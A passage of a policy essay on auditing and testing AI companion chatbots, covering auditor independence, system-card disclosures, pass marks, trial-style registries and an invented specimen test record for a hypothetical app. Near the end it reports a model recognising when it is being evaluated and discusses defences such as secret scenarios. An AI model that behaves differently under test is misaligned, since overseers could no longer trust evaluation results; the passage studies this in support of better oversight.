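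In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies. The difference suggests that a regulator needs expertise to enforce even an audit rule based on simple arithmetic. A rule about emotional reliance would be much harder to enforce, and Wren's makers would have more room to argue that it did not apply.

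### Audits of the largest AI developers

Several new schemes in 2026 give outsiders unusually good access to the largest developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff from METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

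These schemes could help users, since an assessor with internal access might find a warning like the one OpenAI's testers gave before the GPT-4o update. But most of the assessors specialise in other dangers. METR is known for measuring how well AI agents complete long tasks on their own, and Apollo for studying whether models deceive their developers. Transluce is the clearest exception, because it has tested how chatbots respond to delusions and mania. Whether it examines these responses inside OpenAI depends on the scope the two organisations agreed.

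Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the standards require. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

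The Illinois act resembles California's SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk and limits it to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If a chatbot made a thousand people's delusions worse one at a time, no single incident would approach that threshold. An auditor who applied the same definition in Illinois could give a developer a clean report without examining how its products affect users.

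Adding these effects to the audits would be fairly cheap, because the auditors, access and reporting rules will already exist. The schemes would also need psychologists and a duty to examine the product as well as the model. Even then, they would cover only the largest developers, which excludes the firm behind Wren.

### Independence and accreditation

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. An auditor that charges $200,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years would lose $1.8 million in later fees if the client dropped it over a harsh first-year report. The Digital Services Act limits the problem by restricting other business between the auditor and the company, banning fees that depend on the result, and requiring a new auditor after ten years. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews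 with 16 experts and practitioners, found that New York's law had not clearly defined an independent auditor.

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest is an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while the true figure was 59%. For the other group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and spot-checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

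The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than reliance, because a second inspector can put another probe in the chimney. But AI regulators could copy most of the scheme. AI companion companies could pay into a fund in proportion to their number of users, and the regulator could assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their simulated conversations.

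Independent auditors may still lack the expertise to judge behavioural tests. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI auditing lacks the standard tools and metrics of financial auditing, and that developers often document their work poorly. The EU's AI Act uses "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states approve to assess certain high-risk systems. Approval is more useful if member states test whether an organisation can find faults than if they only check its paperwork.

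An accreditation body could test an auditor's expertise directly. It could build ten versions of a companion app, hide a fault in some of them, such as discouraging teenagers from seeing friends, and ask the auditor which were faulty. If each version had an even chance of having a fault, an auditor who guessed would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. The accreditation body would have to change the faults regularly, or auditors would learn to spot the faults used in the test instead of learning to judge apps.

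Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The AI Security Institute's technology chief used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Banning such hires would be a mistake, because people who have built these systems know where to look for problems. The risk of leniency is greater when staff expect to return to the industry, as some on short contracts may. Public declarations of interests and a waiting period before staff join a company they have assessed would reduce this risk without excluding people with industry experience. A legal right of access would also help, because an institute that relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism.

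### Experts and the public

Hiring more psychologists and statisticians would not answer the objection that experts should not decide alone how people may live with AI. Pi and colleagues warn against treating such problems as solvable only by experts, and against a technocracy that hides its values behind seemingly neutral experiments. Even if a trial shows that Wren's users spend three fewer hours a week with friends, deciding whether the comfort they get in return is worth it requires a value judgement.

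Citizens' forums are one response, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons argued in his earlier proposal for citizens' assemblies. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can weigh such questions without knowing how to build AI systems. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office and researchers in Manchester held two five-day citizens' juries, each with 18 members, to consider whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or easier to explain. The jurors favoured accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much.

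A forum on AI companions could decide how much privacy to give up for better detection of suicidal users, or whether an app may tell a child that it loves her. It could also consider replies that clinicians disagree about because their values differ. Judging the statistics of a trial would be a poor use of the forum's time, and it would have to depend on whichever expert explained them best.

A forum of thirty-six people is too small to represent a country precisely, and its organisers can influence its conclusions through their choice of questions and witnesses. A panel on Wren should include teenagers, people who like their companions and people who have been harmed by one. The teenagers would need protection if they talked about their own experiences. The regulator could publish the forum's conclusions and explain any departure from them, so that the public can see whose judgement prevailed.

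## What test disclosures contain and what a useful record would contain

Even an expert regulator can judge only the tests it can see. Developers describe many of their tests in system cards, documents they publish alongside new models, but only a small part of these covers behavioural effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is about 210 pages long, and its tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating take up about four of them.

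### What system cards report

To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write the character, aims and tactics of a simulated user, and an older Claude model plays that user. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 passed 60% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 94% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

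The card gives margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points for these two results, but not the number of conversations. For an election test whose size the card does give, the margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals. If the same is true here, the results fit 50 conversations each, with 30 passes through the API and 47 on claude.ai. The older Fable 5 scored 100% on claude.ai. A perfect score in 50 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so the card does not show that the newer model is worse. But the gap between the API and claude.ai is much too large to be chance.

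That gap matters to a firm like the one behind Wren, which uses its model through an API and writes its own prompt. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, published in June, had also reported regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely addressed by changing the claude.ai prompt. API customers do not get that fix. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards, which would be easier if every card listed the faults the developer fixed only in its own app.

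The descriptions of failures are more useful than the scores. Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, and sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help, although it still discouraged self-harm in the same replies. A product company could turn each of these failures into a test scenario the same day. The card also notes that the model became less likely to promise a user with an eating disorder that it would always be available, which is the closest these pages come to discussing emotional reliance. Claude.ai is only for adults, and Anthropic's child-safety tests mostly concern sexual exploitation.

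OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance in teenagers as one of six categories in a set of tests for users under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. The examples are difficult ones from real conversations rather than a sample of ordinary use. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests, and it included both in the card for GPT-5.1. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed a benchmark called MentalHealthBench and further tests with adversarial simulated users. Outsiders can check that OpenAI kept its promise because the promise was public.

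It is less clear what the reliance test measures. When OpenAI introduced the test, it explained that AI graders check whether the model's output breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. If those policies omit some way of making a teenager dependent, the test will miss it too. The card for GPT-5.1 also separated prepared tests, which OpenAI described as close to a worst case, from live measurements, which can show how common a problem is. A reader needs both, because a model can improve on the hardest cases while a milder fault becomes more common.

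The Astra card has a change log, which other developers should consider adding to their own cards. The log shows that OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Without the log, people who had quoted the original scores might never have known they were wrong.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reported the results of automated content safety and tone tests as changes from the previous model, but did not give the previous model's rates. Google also tracks harmful manipulation under a separate safety framework. Companies that make AI companions have mostly published lists of protective features. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, it cited questions from regulators and the press but gave no figures on how its characters had behaved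 with teenagers.

| Disclosure | Effects covered | Sample | Graders | Threshold or comparison | Failures described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Self-harm, disordered eating, influence campaigns | Single prompts and simulated conversations; number not given for self-harm | Rubrics, with review by in-house experts | Earlier Claude models; a threshold for influence campaigns | In detail |
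| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance in under-18s | Hard cases from real use; simulated users | AI graders when the reliance test was introduced | The previous model | Mainly as scores by category |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Content safety and tone | Not given | Automated | The previous model | Briefly |
| Character.AI, October 2025 announcement | None measured | None | None | None | None |

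### Scores without pass marks

Anthropic's results for self-harm have no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 60% was acceptable or what score would have delayed the release. Comparing each model with the last one is a poor substitute for a pass mark. With a margin of error of 14 points, five successive models could each be 4 points worse than the last, a total fall of 20 points, and the developer could truthfully describe every result as within the margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable card, describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. That may well be true, but a developer that repeatedly makes such comparisons also needs to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

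A threshold helps only if the company has decided what happens when a model reaches it. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Fable 5.1 without safety training scored in the range linked to Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because models had apparently reached the test's ceiling and the people they manipulated were simulated. Both reasons are scientifically sound, but they also applied before anyone ran the test, so no score could have been conclusive.

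Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about biological risk in Anthropic's next card. He agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wants to know what higher number would have changed that decision. Anyone who tests an AI companion on teenagers should first answer the same question about emotional reliance.

### Standards that a product can fail

Testers also need a statement of how the product should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) lists the five values the Spec has followed since October: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), from January, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules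 for some high-stakes cases.

Some of these standards can be tested directly. According to the Astra card, OpenAI wants its models never to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, and trains them not to present themselves to under-18s as a substitute for real-world relationships. A tester could run 200 conversations in which a simulated fifteen-year-old cancels plans with a friend, and count the replies that welcome the decision.

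Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This is arguably a better standard, because it allows for a widower who prefers his AI companion to a social club. But a transcript cannot show whether he would endorse his reliance, so the tester has to ask him, preferably some weeks later and after a break from using it, since people may defend a habit more readily while they still have it.

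OpenAI retired much of the Spec's detailed style guidance in October, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This may improve the models, but it is harder to show that a product has used poor judgement than that it has broken a rule. Worked examples can partly reduce this difficulty. If a company publishes 50 difficult conversations with the replies it would consider acceptable, an outsider can test new cases against them.

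Neither document describes Wren. The firm can write a prompt that makes the model depart from its developer's standard, so the firm ought to publish its own standard. A school could then ask, for example, whether the app may tell a pupil that it misses her.

### An index and a register

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 index changed the criteria and added companies, so the fall does not reflect companies' conduct alone. The use of models after release and its effects were among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and this is the information that behavioural evaluation needs most.

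An index like this measures whether a company has disclosed something, so a company can score well by thoroughly describing a weak test. IBM's score of 95, for example, is not evidence of how its models treat lonely teenagers.

A compulsory public register can still leave out useful information. Canada's government released one in November 2025 for AI in its own departments, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. About 86% of the systems are for government employees. The entries describe what each system can do and what the department hopes to gain, usually efficiency, but rarely explain how staff learn to use it or recognise its errors. Some describe the system as a pilot and note uncertainty, some stress accuracy, and some mention no limitations.

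One system at the border agency ranks possible matches to flag high-risk travellers. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost no information about how officers review a flag, and none about how a traveller could challenge the system.

The register is also incomplete, as only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it. Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used to process visa applications, is not listed under that name, and Das and colleagues could not tell whether officials had left it out or called it something else. Their study covers only what the entries contain, so staff may have better training than the register suggests, but readers outside the government have no way to check.

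If a register of behavioural tests asked only for a product's name, purpose and safety features, companies would supply only those. The form also needs separate boxes for uncertainty, failures and the person who made the decision, and someone needs an independent list of products to compare with the register.

### What the public can do with a disclosure

The simplest disclosure tells users that they are dealing with AI. In *Testing Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Köbis, Leib and colleagues describe an experiment on whether this protects people. Participants could earn more money by lying. They first read advice written by either a person or GPT-J, an early open language model, and the researchers told only some of them which it was. People followed the AI's encouragement to lie just as much when they knew it came from an AI. The full paper, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), adds that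 advice to be honest did not make people more honest.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people who are tempted to lie welcome encouragement from any source. But temptation cannot be the whole explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans messages on public policy. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-generated made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed the label.

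Both experiments used short texts, so they do not show how a label affects people over months. Wren's users already know it is software, but some still become attached to it. The reminders that California and New York require every three hours are accurate and easy to provide, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent dependence.

A label about the source also differs from a warning about test results. A parent might react more strongly to a warning that an app discouraged simulated teenagers from seeing friends in one conversation out of 20. Researchers could test such warnings before a legislature makes them compulsory. Even if most users ignored the warnings, schools, journalists and insurers could act on the figures.

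### What researchers and regulators can demand

Vetted researchers can use details that would be useless to the public or dangerous to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, gives such researchers a legal right of access to platform data. A researcher applies to a national regulator with a project on a systemic risk in the EU. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to request a change, either because it does not have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.

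These rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Under the scheme, a public body chooses the researchers, unlike in Anthropic's pilot with three outside teams. Companies can still make access difficult. That October the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Legislators would need to extend the right of access for it to cover an app like Wren.

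Regulators can demand more than researchers can, but they might not publish what they learn. The FTC sent its September 2025 orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under a power that lets it question companies it doesn't suspect of breaking the law. Besides asking about tests, it asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they tell users and parents about risks. The FTC cannot legally publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information it obtains this way.

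The delay in publishing the study is not unusual. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot study would appear in mid-2029, when probably none of the models it covers will still be in use. Such studies can inform a law, but a parent or a school needs a record that is published with the product.

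### How trial registries expose missing results

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the trials of 12 antidepressants that companies submitted to the FDA with those published in journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
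|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA's files held 74, of which 38 (51%) were positive. Turner and colleagues could discover this difference only because the FDA listed trials regardless of their results.

The same thing can happen with simulated conversations, and much faster. Suppose Wren misbehaves in 5% of conversations, and passes a test of 100 conversations if it misbehaves in at most two. Wren would pass a single test about 12% of the time. If the firm ran the test five times, Wren would pass at least once about 47% of the time, and the firm could publish that result without writing anything false.

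A registry prevents this by giving each study an entry before it starts, so missing results are visible. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000. Registration became much more common after leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would stop publishing trials that had not been registered in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government and found that 17 of 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other practices changed in the same period, but the difference is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose a flattering outcome.

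A registry still needs someone to enforce its reporting rules. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) looked at 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law and found that only 41% met the one-year deadline. They attributed this to a lack of enforcement.

App stores could refuse to list an AI companion for minors unless its tests are in the registry, just as journals refused to publish unregistered trials. This would also provide the independent list of products that Canada's register lacks. Registering the thousands of informal tests that developers run would be impractical, but the duty could cover every test that a company intends to use in deciding on a release or making a public claim.

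### A specimen record

The record below is for Wren. Every figure and date in it is invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Wren 4.2, on a model snapshot dated 3 March 2026, with version 31 of the system prompt | Everyone |
| Effects tested | Conduct: pleading with users to stay, or discouraging them from seeing friends. Effect: evenings a week spent with friends | Everyone |
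| Population | Users aged 16 and 17. No tests on younger users | Everyone |
| Plan | Registered on 10 March 2026. To pass, the 95% interval for bad conduct must stay below 3% of conversations, and the interval for lost evenings below 0.3 a week | Everyone |
| Method | 400 simulated conversations of 30 turns with the finished app, then an eight-week trial in which 1,200 users got version 4.2 and 1,200 kept version 4.1 | Everyone |
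| Graders | An AI grader for every conversation and two adolescent psychologists for 200 of them. Kappa was 0.58 between the psychologists, and 0.61 between the AI grader and the verdicts they agreed on | Everyone |
| First simulated test | With version 30 of the prompt, bad conduct in 22 of 400 conversations (5.5%, interval 3.7% to 8.2%). Failed. The firm removed one line from the prompt | Everyone |
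| Second simulated test | With version 31 and new scenarios, bad conduct in 4 of 400 (1.0%, interval 0.4% to 2.5%). Passed | Everyone |
| Trial | 0.10 fewer evenings a week with version 4.2 (interval from 0.27 fewer to 0.07 more). Dropouts: 15% with version 4.2, 16% with 4.1. Passed. Two mental health crises in each group, too few to compare | Everyone |
| Release decision | Released on 1 June 2026 to users aged 16 and over. The chief executive decided, on the advice of the head of safety. One psychologist objected that the limit on lost evenings was too generous | Everyone; the regulator also gets the names and the written objection |
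| Later monitoring | After 30 days, a detector with 85% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-alarm rate had flagged 1.1% of conversations, which implies a true rate of about 0.7%. The firm will withdraw the version if this exceeds 2% | Everyone |
| Withheld | Trial transcripts, for privacy; 300 of the scenarios in the second test, to stop anyone training on them; the rest of the prompt, as a trade secret | Regulator; vetted researchers can apply to study the transcripts on a secure system |

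Different readers would use different rows. The parents of a fifteen-year-old would learn that nobody had tested this version on children her age and that she should not be able to get it. A statistician would notice that the trial passed by only 0.03 of an evening, and that the firm had set the limit itself. An investigator who later found Wren pleading with users would learn that a line in the firm's prompt had caused this once before, and who had approved the release.

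The record also shows what the tests leave out, such as rare crises and any comparison with teenagers who do not use Wren. The failed first test may be the most valuable entry because it shows other firms what to look for, but a company has little reason to volunteer it.

### Gaming, secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers can still game a test by training for it, and a model can game one by recognising it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. One defence is to keep scenarios secret. Another is to generate test prompts with a model that is never used to generate training data. OpenAI does this for half of the prompts in its tests of jailbreaks, which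 are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A company could similarly reserve one simulated teenager for the final test. Anthropic's post on users' well-being also describes testing models on real conversations that users had shared with the company. These are harder for a model to recognise as a test. None of these defences is foolproof, so the specimen includes monitoring after release.

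Little in the specimen is a trade secret. A competitor would gain little from knowing that Wren failed 22 of 400 conversations. The full prompt might help a competitor copy the product, so the specimen omits it and notes the omission. A regulator with a copy of the prompt can check that the firm is not calling it a trade secret to hide an embarrassing line.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold information, and removing names is not always enough. If a record reported one crisis among the sixteen-year-olds at a particular school, classmates would probably know who the student was. Publishing only national totals solves most of this problem, and the regulator can still receive the smaller counts. Access to transcripts is harder, because a teenager who agreed to take part in a trial may not have agreed to let strangers read what she told Wren. The consent form should ask for that permission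 separately.

Writing up a test costs far less than running it. In the earlier example, testing Wren cost $5 million, and a record that took $20,000 of staff time would add 0.4%. The time it takes to read these records is easier to overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least six system cards between 1 September and 17 November 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and some were hundreds of pages long. A standard form would let a small regulator compare products in an afternoon, and a few lines would be enough for a recipe assistant.

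The most difficult objection to honest records is that they may help people sue, which puts a firm that tests at a disadvantage to a rival that does not. A duty to test removes part of this disadvantage, and legislators could remove more by providing that a fault the company found, recorded and fixed before release does not by itself prove negligence. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs a company makes after an accident, so that fear of a lawsuit does not discourage the repair. The protection should not cover a company that recorded a fault and released the product without fixing it.
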